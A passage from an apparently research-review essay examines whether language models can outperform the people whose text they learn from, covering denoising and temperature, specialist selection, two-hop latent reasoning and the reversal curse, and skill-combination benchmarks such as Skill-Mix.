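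That margin is too small to be much use in practice. At a temperature of 0.1, the model would still be right only about 22% of the time. It would also have to learn the probabilities very accurately to tell the two apart. And if just two of the 99 guessers believed the same wrong answer, that answer would become the most likely one.

Abreu and colleagues tested denoising with invented facts, which could not have appeared in a model's pretraining data. They kept the structure of a real database of facts but gave its entries fictional names, producing about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts, such as who governs a certain place. Each simulated expert knew a fixed share of these facts and had a false version of each of the others, in which another entity of the same type replaced the correct one. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small base model from 2019, on ten million paragraphs by these experts.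 With 100 experts, each right about 20% of the facts, the model completed more than 80% of the facts correctly at a temperature of zero, but its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts at a temperature of 1.

### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the same idea on real people's mistakes. They trained networks of 50 million parameters on records of human games from the website Lichess, with moves written as text. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 on the site's Glicko-2 scale, which resembles Elo. Two others had limits of 1300 and 1500. The training data included moves and results but no ratings, rules or board positions. To rate each network, the researchers had it play 300 games against three levels of Stockfish. A network lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

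At a temperature of 0.001, the networks that learned from players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They surpassed those players only at low temperatures.

The improvement came from a small number of positions. In 100 games by the weakest players' network, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 increased the estimated chance of winning after a move by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. The network found Stockfish's preferred move 30% of the time instead of 23%. This would be expected if weak players usually make sensible moves but sometimes blunder, and different players blunder in different positions. Most players would then choose a sensible move in any given position, and a low temperature favors the moves that most players choose.

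The third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training data were not diverse enough. A player rated 1000 may play much like one rated 1500 with random mistakes added, but a player rated 1500 may not be a noisy version of one rated 2000. In common positions, they found less variety in the players' moves in the data sets with higher rating limits. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on three data sets and on positions common enough to measure, which excludes most of the middle of the game. The two successful networks also ended up at about the same rating, so perhaps 1500 is roughly the best that a network of this size can do from move records alone. In that case, the third network would have failed with diverse data too.

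Author inference suggests another limit, because the authors most likely to have written the context get the most weight in the vote. After a badly played opening, a model sampled at low temperature produces the move most popular among players who open that way.

Zhang and colleagues also tested pretrained language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters on questions about Wikipedia passages, and found that lower temperatures improved the answers. This confirms that sampling noise reduces accuracy in language as well. It doesn't show transcendence, because nobody knows how the people who wrote the training text would have scored. Zhang and colleagues warn that denoising is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

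Denoising is harmful for rare combinations of knowledge and skills, because a low temperature that removes blunders also removes an answer that only 1% of authors would give.

### Voting on words and voting on answers

The example with six wrong answers assumed that each answer is a single token. Most answers are longer, and the software applies the temperature to one token at a time. Suppose a model is asked to name an American state, and it assigns a probability of 0.4 to "Ohio", the right answer, and 0.3 each to "New York" and "New Jersey". "Ohio" is the most probable answer, but "New" is the most probable first word, with 0.6. At a temperature of zero, the model begins with "New" and can no longer be right. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "Ohio" falls from 0.4 to about 0.31.

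Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, give a similar example and prove that using a low temperature is not in general the same as sharpening the probabilities of whole answers. Sharpening means raising each complete answer's probability to a power above one and then rescaling. Squaring gives "Ohio" about 47%. There are too many possible long answers to compute this exactly, so Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly rewriting parts of an answer and tending to keep versions that are more probable under the model. On tests of mathematics, programming and science, this brought the accuracy of base models, without further training, close to that of the same models after reinforcement learning, and sometimes above it.

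Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, dispute the explanation for these gains. They find that such methods don't come close to the sharpened distribution with a realistic amount of computing. A much cruder procedure, which writes several answers in parallel and periodically keeps only the most probable ones, recovers most of the benefit. When they trained models to match the sharpened distribution more closely, accuracy exceeded that of ordinary low-temperature sampling only if the model was already fairly well suited to the task. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) reports more favorable results for a related kind of training, with gains of up to 23 points on a set of competition mathematics problems.

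Sharpening can only help if the model already favours right answers. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) expresses this as a gap, the average log-probability of correct answers minus that of incorrect ones. A little more sharpening raises accuracy when the gap is positive and lowers it when the gap is negative. A right answer that people phrase in many ways is at a disadvantage because its probability is split among the phrasings.

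### Following the right specialist

Selection doesn't require a low temperature. It relies on the fact that lawyers write much of what there is to read about law. For a question x, let g(a | x) be the probability that the text comes from author a, which is the same quantity as p(a | context) in the formula for author inference. Let r_x(a) be that author's expected reward on the question. Theorem 2.1 of Abreu and colleagues says that a model which learned from two authors, a and b, can transcend them only if

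average over x of [ (r_x(a) − r_x(b)) × (g(a | x) − g(b | x)) ] > 0

In other words, each author must tend to write more than the other about the questions they answer better. The proof starts from the model's reward on x at a temperature of 1, which is g(a | x) r_x(a) + g(b | x) r_x(b). The model beats author a only if the average of g(b | x) × (r_x(b) − r_x(a)) is positive, and it beats author b only if the average of g(a | x) × (r_x(a) − r_x(b)) is positive. Adding the two conditions gives the theorem.

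Two specialists who are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's would each score 60% on a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field, the model's accuracy in either field is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. If each wrote half of the text in both fields, the model would score 60%, the same as either specialist. If each wrote mostly about the other's field, the model would score lower than both.

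The theorem's condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the first specialist were right 90% of the time in both fields and everything else stayed the same. The condition would still hold, but the model would score 84%, less than the first specialist, because the second specialist's weak answers in the first field would lower its score.

A low temperature adds to the effect of selection, and how much it adds depends on the kind of mistakes the specialists make. If each specialist always gives the same answer to the same question, the model at zero temperature repeats whoever wrote more about the field, and the 78% in the first example becomes 90%. If the specialists instead make mistakes at random, choosing the most common answer also removes those mistakes, and the model's accuracy approaches 100%.

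In their experiment on selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the invented facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert knowledge of only 1% or 10% of all facts, with more of it in some areas than in others. They varied how strictly the experts kept to areas they knew. At the strictest setting, experts never wrote about an area in which they knew nothing. At the loosest, they wrote down facts from such an area a fifth as often as facts from an area they knew completely. Given enough experts, the model reached almost perfect accuracy, and it did better the more strictly the experts kept to their subjects. Even the loosest setting is quite favourable to the model, however, and people in many online arguments probably keep to what they know much less than these experts did.

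Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, points out that the people who write most about a topic are not always those who know most about it. So language models answer questions about water like a hydrologist, but also answer questions about astrology like an astrologer. When he asked GPT-4, a post-trained model, about Virgos, it listed their supposed traits as facts. He expects poor answers on conspiracy theories and partisan politics for the same reason.

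Selection can work for the question about the encryption ban, but only if some authors know both fields and the context singles them out.

### Joining facts from different specialists

In skill generalization, none of the test questions appears in the training data, although other questions of the same form may. Abreu and colleagues studied this with two-hop questions, which a model answers by chaining two facts. For example, naming the award that the screenwriter of an invented film received requires both who wrote the film and which award that person won.

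Each simulated expert knew a single area and made no mistakes in it. The researchers fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on six million paragraphs of single facts, together with up to 80,000 two-hop facts whose two parts came from the same expert's area. The two-hop facts taught the model the form of the question. The test used two-hop facts whose parts came from different areas, so no expert knew both parts.

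| Training | Accuracy on questions that span two areas |
|---|---|
| Guessing the most common entity of the right type (no chaining) | 20% |
| Single facts plus 80,000 two-hop facts | 34% |
| The same, with each paragraph of single facts phrased in several ways | 37% |
| The same as the second row, but the model names the linking entity before it answers | over 60% |

The model's accuracy should be compared with the 20% achievable by guessing. The questions were designed so that no expert could answer any of them from knowledge, so a model that only guessed well would satisfy the definition of transcendence. A gain of 14 points over guessing suggests that the model sometimes combined the two facts, but it failed on about two-thirds of the questions even though it could recall nearly all of the single facts. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-hop examples in training. Rephrasing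 those examples made no difference, and in preliminary trials larger models were only slightly better.

Abreu and colleagues explain why a network might learn to chain facts by comparing two ways to store its training data. It could memorise every two-hop fact separately, or store the single facts once and add a procedure for chaining them. If learning favours the simpler solution, the network should learn the procedure once the two-hop examples outnumber the single facts by enough to offset the procedure's added complexity. The experiment had 80,000 two-hop examples and 54,500 single facts, so on this account the network should have learned to chain facts unless the procedure was very complex. It only partly did. Either the procedure is complex for this kind of network to represent, or training doesn't reliably find the simplest solution.

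The result in the last row of the table comes from chain of thought, in which a model writes intermediate steps before its answer. Abreu and colleagues note that this turns the problem back into selection. One expert knows who wrote the film, and once the model has written that name, another expert knows the award. An author in the training data could have written each step, even though no single author could have written them all.

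### What carries over to an ordinary base model

These experiments show that a model trained to imitate its sources can give answers that none of them could. Their percentages are weak evidence of how often a large base model would do so, because the models tested were small and learned the invented facts through fine-tuning, mostly from sentences built on a few templates. They were also trained on tens of thousands of examples of the same kind of question as the test. A base model's ordinary training text contains many more kinds of reasoning but may never combine the two fields in question in any form.

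Some of the differences favour the base model. Real subjects overlap, and a link that the simulated experts never made may be common in textbooks. Other differences favour the experiment. Its experts made no mistakes, and its facts fit together mechanically because the answer to one step is the starting point of the next, whereas a lawyer and a cryptographer may not use the same word for the thing that connects their fields.

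I would expect the order of difficulty to carry over more reliably than the numbers. Following a specialist is easier than joining two specialists' facts, and joining them is easier if the model writes down the link. (Tests of models on real facts are the subject of the next section.)

### Five mechanisms and four standards

Cunningham reached similar conclusions earlier using a different approach. He models people who learn about the world from limited experience and write down answers, and a computer that learns to predict those answers. In his model, the computer can outperform people through five mechanisms.

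- *Noise*: it averages out the variation in people's answers.
- *Specialization*: it answers like the people who write about the topic.
- *Interpolation*: it fills the gaps between what different people know.
- *Priors*: it starts from different assumptions about which patterns are likely, and so finds a pattern in people's records that they missed.
- *Tacit knowledge*: it learns judgements that people can make but can't explain, and someone then uses it to search for things that would be judged well.

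The first three correspond to denoising, selection and generalization. The other two are not covered by the taxonomy of Abreu and colleagues, who acknowledge that it omits the discovery of new skills.

Cunningham's example of interpolation, put in terms of house prices, needs only arithmetic. One person knows that a house costs 8 with a garden and a garage, and 4 with only the garage. Another knows that it costs 8 with both, and 6 with only the garden. Neither person knows the price of a house without a garden or a garage. A computer that learns from both people can work out that the garden adds 4 and the garage adds 2, so a house without them costs 2. This works because the model assumes that the two effects add together. The lawyer's and the cryptographer's knowledge has no such simple common structure, so a model would first have to learn how a technical fact bears on a legal test.

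He also distinguishes four meanings of "superhuman", according to whose error the computer has to match or beat.

| Standard | Whose error sets the bar | What is enough to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | The average person's | Less noise, or specialization |
| Medium | That of everyone's answers averaged together | Less noise, or specialization |
| Strong | The best single person's | Less noise, or specialization |
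| Super-strong | That of whoever is best on each question | Interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge |

The strong standard is essentially transcendence, except that it allows a tie. It can be harder or easier to meet than the medium standard, because a crowd's average can be better or worse than its best member. None of the first three standards requires a model to combine what different people know. Even the super-strong standard doesn't strictly require it, because better priors or tacit knowledge could be enough. A high score against individual experts is therefore poor evidence that a model has combined different people's knowledge.

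In 2023, Cunningham could not name a clear question that a language model answers correctly and no human can. His nearest candidates were tasks such as writing a Shakespearean sonnet about a particular television episode, or translating between two languages that no one person speaks, but he knew of no explicit confirmation for these. In *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (2026), he writes that models trained on human judgement rarely go beyond human expertise, and cites the work on transcendence as an exception. He expects new knowledge to come mainly from models post-trained against the world itself, for instance on problems whose solutions a computer can check.

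### When everyone makes the same mistake

The standard example of the wisdom of crowds is a weight-guessing competition at a fair, which Francis Galton studied in 1906. The median of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. The online essay *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* uses this case to argue that a language model's ability is limited by the crowd's rather than by any individual's. One reader replied that this is true only to the extent that human error is noise, and that most of it might be bias.

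If the authors' errors come from bias, a low temperature makes the model less accurate. Suppose again that 40% of authors are right, but that the other 60% all give the same wrong answer. The model is right 40% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 31% at 0.5, and its accuracy falls to 0% as the temperature approaches zero.

More authors don't help either. *Odds Law* (2026) considers voters who are independent apart from some shared influence, such as the same schooling. It proves that as their number grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that this influence makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right. Even if the correlation between voters is only 0.1, a million of them give no steadier a result than ten independent ones. Much web text repeats other web text, so the number of pages that make a claim greatly overstates the number of independent voters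 behind it.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports results for a vote among 15 language models, presumably post-trained, instead of authors. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the multiple-choice questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, the score needed to meet Cunningham's super-strong standard. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. Models share much of their training data, so their errors probably overlap more than those of human authors.

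Selection can overcome a widespread error if specialists don't share it. If 95% of people believe a myth, but each of the 5% who know better writes 20 times as much about the subject, the correct answer makes up just over half of the text. When the specialists share the error, neither denoising nor selection can correct it. The model may have learned other facts that contradict the error, but the error remains the most likely continuation when someone asks the question directly.

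Cunningham suggests a way around this when the error is in people's theory. Suppose astronomers misunderstood the motion of Venus but recorded its positions accurately, and a model learned the true pattern from their records. If the model were asked where Venus will be on 16 June, we would expect it to give the astronomers' wrong answer. If it were instead given the opening words of an observation, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", we would expect it to continue with the true position. The example is hypothetical, and Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model outperforming people this way.

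## Can models join facts that were never written down together?

A model that has learned two facts often fails to give the answer that follows from them unless it first writes down the step in between. Abreu and colleagues found this with small models and invented experts. Researchers have tested larger models with the same kind of two-hop question, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" The model has to answer "Yoko Ono" without first mentioning John Lennon, who links the two facts.

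### The compositionality gap

A wrong answer to a two-hop question may only mean that the model doesn't know one of the facts. In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, Ofir Press and colleagues (2023) looked only at questions whose parts a model answers correctly one at a time, to isolate failures to join the facts. The *compositionality gap* is the share of those questions that the model still gets wrong. Suppose a model recalls both facts for 800 out of 1,000 two-hop questions and answers 480 of those 800 correctly. The gap is the remaining 320 out of 800, or 40%.

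Press and colleagues found that the gap did not shrink as models grew. According to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024), this was because larger models improved faster at recalling single facts than at combining them. A larger model that recalled both facts for 950 of the 1,000 questions and answered 570 of those correctly would have a higher score but the same 40% gap.

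### Right answers without joining anything

A model can also correctly answer a two-hop question, such as "Who is the widow of the man who sang *Imagine*?", without joining any facts. Its training data may contain the whole answer, since many pages describe Yoko Ono that way. It may instead guess a famous name or associate the song with her.

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) looked for such shortcuts by deleting part of each question. The researchers built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. One example is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which should be completed with Yoko Ono. If a model gives the same answer to "The spouse of the performer is", it is guessing a famous person, and if it does so for "The spouse of Imagine is", it is relying on her association with the song. For each of six pretrained models, the researchers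 discarded every question that the model could answer in either way, which removed between about 8,000 and 11,700 questions per model. The filter can miss memorised answers, because a model that has memorised a complete sentence may not give the answer when part of the sentence is missing.

Shortcuts make the compositionality gap look smaller than it is. Suppose the model in the first example uses a shortcut to find the right answer in 30% of the cases where it fails to join two facts. Its 480 correct answers out of 800 would then include about 343 where it joined the facts and 137 where it used a shortcut. The real gap would be 57% instead of 40%. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, report that memorised answers can explain much, but not all, of models' success on questions about real facts.

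### Signs of the link inside the model

Yang and colleagues looked for the link in a model's internal activity instead of in its answers. They tested three LLaMA-2 base models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, on 45,595 prompts of 52 types. One was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the link is Stevie Wonder. They checked whether his name became more prominent in the model's internal state when "Superstition" replaced "Thriller", a song by someone else. At each model's best layer, the linking name became more prominent in 71% of cases for the smallest model, 72% for the middle one and 78% for the largest, compared with 50% expected by chance.

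To test the second step, Yang and colleagues adjusted the model's internal state slightly to make Stevie Wonder more prominent, then checked whether its prediction moved closer to the one it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did in 64%, 65% and 61% of cases for the three model sizes, so larger models were better at identifying the link but no better at using it. The researchers suggest this may be why the compositionality gap did not shrink with size.

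Both steps worked in up to 46% of prompts for the smallest model, compared with 25% by chance, but the results varied greatly by type of question. For the largest model, 12 of the 52 types exceeded 64%, the rate expected if each step worked 80% of the time, independently of the other. The rate was high at every model size for questions about the national anthem of the country led by a given president. Reference works often put a country's president and anthem on the same page, which may have helped. The test counts even a tiny shift in the right direction as a success, so these percentages don't show how often the models would have answered correctly.

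### Facts that a model can recite but not use

Shortcuts are hard to rule out when nobody knows exactly what a model was trained on. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about some of these people and asked the same kinds of questions about the others. Answering "Was Anya born in an even month?", for instance, requires one stored fact and one trivial step.

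The models could state everyone's birth month with 100% accuracy, but they failed to tell whether the month was even-numbered unless they wrote it down first. They failed even though the fine-tuning included 25,000 questions, many more than it should take to learn which of the twelve months are even. When comparing two people on an attribute with 100 possible values, the models did barely better than guessing, even after 2.5 million training questions. Training them on answers with written steps did not help them answer without writing the steps.

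GPT-4, a post-trained model, had similar trouble. It correctly gave the birthdays of 99% of 4,779 celebrities, but when it had to answer immediately whether someone was born in an even month, it was right only 50.7% of the time. It could correctly answer immediately whether the sum of two numbers up to 12 is even, so the difficulty was not in recognizing even numbers. When asked which of two celebrities was born first, it was right for 81.6% of all pairs, but for only 52.3% of pairs born between 1900 and 1910. This pattern would appear if the model could use only the approximate period when each person lived, and not the exact dates it can recite.

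Models did worst at *inverse search*, which means finding a person from an attribute after training only on texts that give the person first. Models trained on the fact that Anya Forger was born on 2 October 1996 in Princeton could not produce her name when asked who was born there on that date. Accuracy was virtually 0%, whatever the prompt, training method, amount of data or model size, unless the training data also contained the facts in reverse order. This is probably because next-token prediction on such texts trains a model to estimate the probability of a date given the name before it, but not the probability of a name given a date. Another group independently found the same effect and called it the "reversal curse".

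Real text often states a fact in both directions, so GPT-4 could still name 42% of the celebrities from their birth date, birthplace and occupation. In a test with famous two-line Chinese poems, it gave the second line from the first 66.5% of the time, but the first from the second only 7.3%.

Combining two fields often requires inverse search, which means going from content to a name. Legal writing usually names a ruling and then explains what the tribunal decided, but someone who starts with a technical fact about a cipher has to find the relevant ruling from its content.

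### Facts learned in separate documents

Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned four large post-trained models, including Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of invented facts. In one pair, for instance, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two facts in a pair always appeared in separate documents, and each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included a two-hop question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with its answer. The researchers tested the models on the two-hop questions for the other 243 pairs.

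The models recalled the single facts perfectly and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. Without written steps, their accuracy was no better than chance. In the two models where the researchers could measure this, the right city was also no more probable than a random city from the other answers, so sampling many answers would not have helped.

Llama 3 8B Instruct did better when the two facts of a pair appeared in the same training document, answering some of the questions without written steps. It also answered some without fine-tuning when the prompt listed the two facts among those for ten other pairs. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a shared document lets the model learn to predict the city directly from Russ's name. If so, the model is no longer joining two facts, because it already learned the combined fact in training.

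The clearest success came from pairs in which only one fact was new. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B Instruct that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked who created that person's favourite language, which required a fact from pretraining. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model answered correctly about 20% of the time. No document connects the fictional person with the creator of Scala, so the model must have joined the two facts itself. It knew the pretraining fact in about 65% of cases, so it correctly combined roughly three in ten of the pairs for which it had both facts.

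This experiment is encouraging for people who want a model to combine facts, since most of the facts that interest them come from pretraining. It also shows that models combine facts unreliably, even when the question spells out the chain.

### A pattern scattered over many documents

Sometimes a model can work out a fact that none of its training documents contains. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict the distance and direction from places with names like "City 50337" to known cities. City 50337 was Paris, but the training data never said so, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away. When asked which country City 50337 was in or what people ate there, the fine-tuned models gave the right answer consistently more often than a baseline that allowed for guessing. They answered without writing out their reasoning and without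 seeing any of the distances in the prompt.

The same paper reports success on four other tasks. In one, models were given only the results of single flips of a coin and could then identify how biased it was. In another, they were given only inputs and outputs of an unnamed function and could then write its definition or compute its inverse. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks used to compare them. But the ability was unreliable, and the models failed to learn some functions at all.

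GPT-3.5 did worse on every task when the researchers put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the models probably work out the hidden fact during training rather than when asked about it. This may explain why they succeed here and fail with Russ and Hay. The idea that City 50337 is Paris improves the model's predictions on thousands of documents, so training strengthens it. A connection between Russ and Showing doesn't improve predictions on any document that mentions only one of them.

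*Connecting the Dots* therefore supports one kind of combination, in which many scattered observations have a common explanation. Cunningham's hypothetical model, which learns the true motion of Venus from astronomers' records, would need this ability. A lawyer's question about one cipher is less promising, because a single link between a treaty and an algorithm explains very little other text. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes related findings, including that models learn more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones when other training data show which sources are reliable.

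### Where the second fact is stored

The best-known explanation for these failures is about the order in which a network computes. These language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token, the network keeps a list of numbers called a hidden state, which each layer updates, partly with information from earlier tokens. While the network processes a single token, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones.

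When a model completes "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", the early layers look up the performer, so the hidden state at "Imagine" comes to represent John Lennon. The middle layers carry this information to the last word of the prompt. The later layers then have to look up Lennon's spouse, but they can't if the network stores that fact only in its early layers, which the computation has already passed. Writing out "John Lennon" helps because the early layers then receive the name as input and can look up his spouse.

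Biran and colleagues found this sequence in six pretrained models. They copied hidden states into another prompt that made the model describe in words what those states represented. On questions that LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, the link first appeared at layer 7.7 of 40 on average, and the answer at layer 16.9. They also copied hidden states from later layers into earlier ones and let the computation continue from there. For up to 66% of the questions a model had got wrong, at least one such change produced the right answer. Some of these successes could be luck, since there were hundreds of pairs of layers to choose from, but the result is what one would expect if the needed fact were in a layer the computation had already passed.

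Their data on timing are less convincing. If models fail because they identify the link too late, the link should appear in later layers for wrong answers than for right ones. It appeared later in four of the six models, by three layers at most, and slightly earlier in the other two.

Other methods also provide evidence that models identify the link before the answer. In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025), Gemma-2-27B was given pairs of terms connected by an unstated link and had to complete another pair. It reached high accuracy after 20 examples, and its internal states suggested that it identified the link first. Balesni and colleagues cite an analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a post-trained model, that found true two-hop computation alongside shortcuts. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), however, questions whether the steps of a multi-hop answer line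 up with successive layers, and looks for a probabilistic account of how models use the facts.

Balesni and colleagues argue that layer order is not the only cause. If a network stored facts in random layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order, and the models should have answered about half of the questions about invented people. They did no better than chance. The researchers then forced the right order by training the first fact of each pair into Llama's lower layers and the second into higher ones, but this did not help. They suspect the problem is how the network represents the name that links the two facts. When the model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output, and that representation may be unsuitable as the input for another lookup.

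Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, combine the two explanations. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 artificial facts and 273,600 two-hop questions. These training questions left out 2,000 of the facts. The model learned to answer test questions in which one of the omitted facts came first, but its accuracy stayed near chance whenever one came second. Its lower layers identified the link correctly in both cases.

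The difference comes from what the upper layers learn. When the model learns a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers pass it to the output. The upper layers learn to look up a fact from an internal representation of the link only if that fact has served as the second step in training. To test this explanation, Zhang, Wang and colleagues made the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, so that the model could use the same lookup twice. Accuracy on the questions the model had failed rose to 97% when only the second fact was one of the 2,000, and to 84% when both were. With real facts in ordinary sentences, the figures were 79% and 66%.

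This account fits the experiments with Russ and Scala well. The fact about Scala's creator has probably appeared as a second step many times in text about programming, for instance in sentences about "the language's creator", so the model can reach it from a new first fact. But Hay's birthplace had only appeared as a fact on its own. The account also explains why forcing the facts into the right layers did not help. The upper layers still had not learned to start from the lower layers' representation of the link.

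This implies that, for rare combinations of facts, how people have used a fact may matter as much as how often they have stated it. A treaty rule that lawyers apply to hundreds of situations should be easier for a model to recall in a new context than one that appears only in lists of rules. Nobody seems to have tested this directly on a large base model.

### Two and three hops in recent models

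Ryan Greenblatt repeated the two-hop test on much stronger models around the start of 2026, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*. His questions connect facts that are unlikely to appear together, such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. They have so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time. He also avoided phrases such as "the 17th US president", which a model may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson. The results that follow all come from post-trained models.

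| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, best setting | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

The filler is a count from 1 to 300 after the question, which gives the model more tokens to process but no information. At four hops, every model scored at or near chance. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single steps correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. If Gemini 3 Pro knows the single facts about as well, its compositionality gap on two-hop questions is about 40%, even with filler.

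The figures for Gemini are less certain than the others because its hidden reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt began the model's answer for it and counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong. He puts the chance that undetected reasoning greatly inflated the scores at a little under 10%. Scores also depend on which facts are used. On better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%.

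The models are much better at recalling two facts side by side than one after the other. When Greenblatt asked for the sum of two numerical facts, Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. When he asked for the element with that sum as its atomic number, which adds a lookup that can't start until the sum is ready, they scored 7.3% and 36.0%. The layer-order explanation predicts this drop. But filler improved the scores considerably, even though information still moves only upwards at each token and the link can't return to the lowest layers. The number of layers is therefore probably not the only limit.

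Opus 4.5 answered two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly when Greenblatt put tables of all the facts in the prompt and repeated the tables and the question. Chaining facts is easy for a model this strong, and most of the difficulty comes from doing it with facts stored in the weights.

Smaller base models can't chain facts even when the facts are in the prompt. A later part of Allen-Zhu's series, also titled *Physics of Language Models* (2026), reports tests on models with up to 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, paired each person with someone born in the same year, and asked when one of those other people was born. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens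 of unrelated text.

The older conclusion that models hardly ever join stored facts without written steps is therefore out of date for strong post-trained models. The finding that the gap does not shrink with size is harder to assess, because the newer models differ from GPT-4 in data and post-training as well as size. Opus 4 also did better than its successor, Opus 4.5, so nobody can attribute the improvement to size alone. It is also unclear how much of the improvement a base model would show. Allen-Zhu and Li's results on inverse search seem more likely to last, because they depend on the order in which training text presents a fact. They report that their counterexamples still held for Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7, but both models are older than Gemini 3 Pro.

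### Separate documents and separate authors

One person may know facts that appear only in separate documents. A lawyer who once worked as a cryptographer, for example, may publish papers on both subjects and never mention one in the other. A forum thread can also bring together facts that no single participant knew in combination. For a model that learns by predicting one document at a time, documents matter more than authors, because a document that contains both facts can teach the connection directly, however many people wrote it. Experiments that keep the facts in separate documents are therefore a good test of whether a model can join them on its own.

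These experiments are a poor test of author inference. In the experiment with Russ and Hay, both facts came from the same fictional story and had the same question-and-answer format, so nothing suggested that different writers knew them. The model failed for some other reason. A question about treaties and ciphers might add another obstacle, because a model could be able to join the two facts but still write as someone who knows only one of them. Researchers could test this by teaching a model one fact in the style of legal briefs and the other in the style of technical manuals, then comparing the results with those for a pair taught in a single style.

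A two-hop question such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" also shows the model which facts to look up and in what order. A question about whether an export ban is lawful doesn't mention that the answer depends on whether a substitute is available abroad, so the model first has to notice that this technical fact matters. A model that fails on two-hop questions will probably fail on this one too unless it writes out its steps, but passing them doesn't show that it would notice the connection.

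## Can models combine skills that no text combines?

Some post-trained models can write short texts that combine skills in ways their training data probably never did, if the prompt lists the skills. Models are much less reliable when they learned two skills separately and have to apply one to the result of the other in a single pass. Unlike a fact, a skill applies to many inputs. Anyone who can write a metaphor can write one about sewing, so researchers don't have to invent facts to ask for a combination that nobody has written down.

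### Writing to a random list of skills

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tests how many skills a model can show in one short text. It uses 101 language skills that have a Wikipedia entry or listing, and 100 topics that are uncommon but not obscure, such as gardening. For each trial, software draws k skills and one topic at random. The prompt defines each skill and gives an example. The model may write at most k − 1 sentences, so at least one sentence must show more than one skill.

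In one trial, GPT-4 had to write about duelling and include a self-serving bias, a metaphor, some everyday physics and a statistical syllogism, which infers something about one person from what is true of most similar people. It wrote a boast in which a duellist says that he is as certain to win as objects are to fall, that he must be nimble because most famous duellists are, and that only uneven ground could make him lose.

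GPT-4 also did most of the grading. It gave one point for each skill and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the required length. The models wrote three texts per trial, and only the best one counted. These are the shares of trials that got full marks.

| Number of skills | GPT-4 | GPT-4, stricter version | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 95% | 53% | 28% |
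| 3 | 68% | 66% | 20% | 2% |
| 4 | 52% | 48% | 8% | 0% |
| 5 | 36% | 12% | 4% | not tested |
| 6 | 29% | 8% | not tested | not tested |

The stricter version leaves out the 17 most common skills and gives no point for a skill that the text mentions by name. All of these models are post-trained, because the test requires a model to follow instructions, so the results are only weak evidence of how often a base model would write such a text. Current models would probably score higher. People can also do the task. Yu and colleagues tried questions with four skills themselves and took just over seven minutes per question on average.

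### Does a rare combination make a new text?

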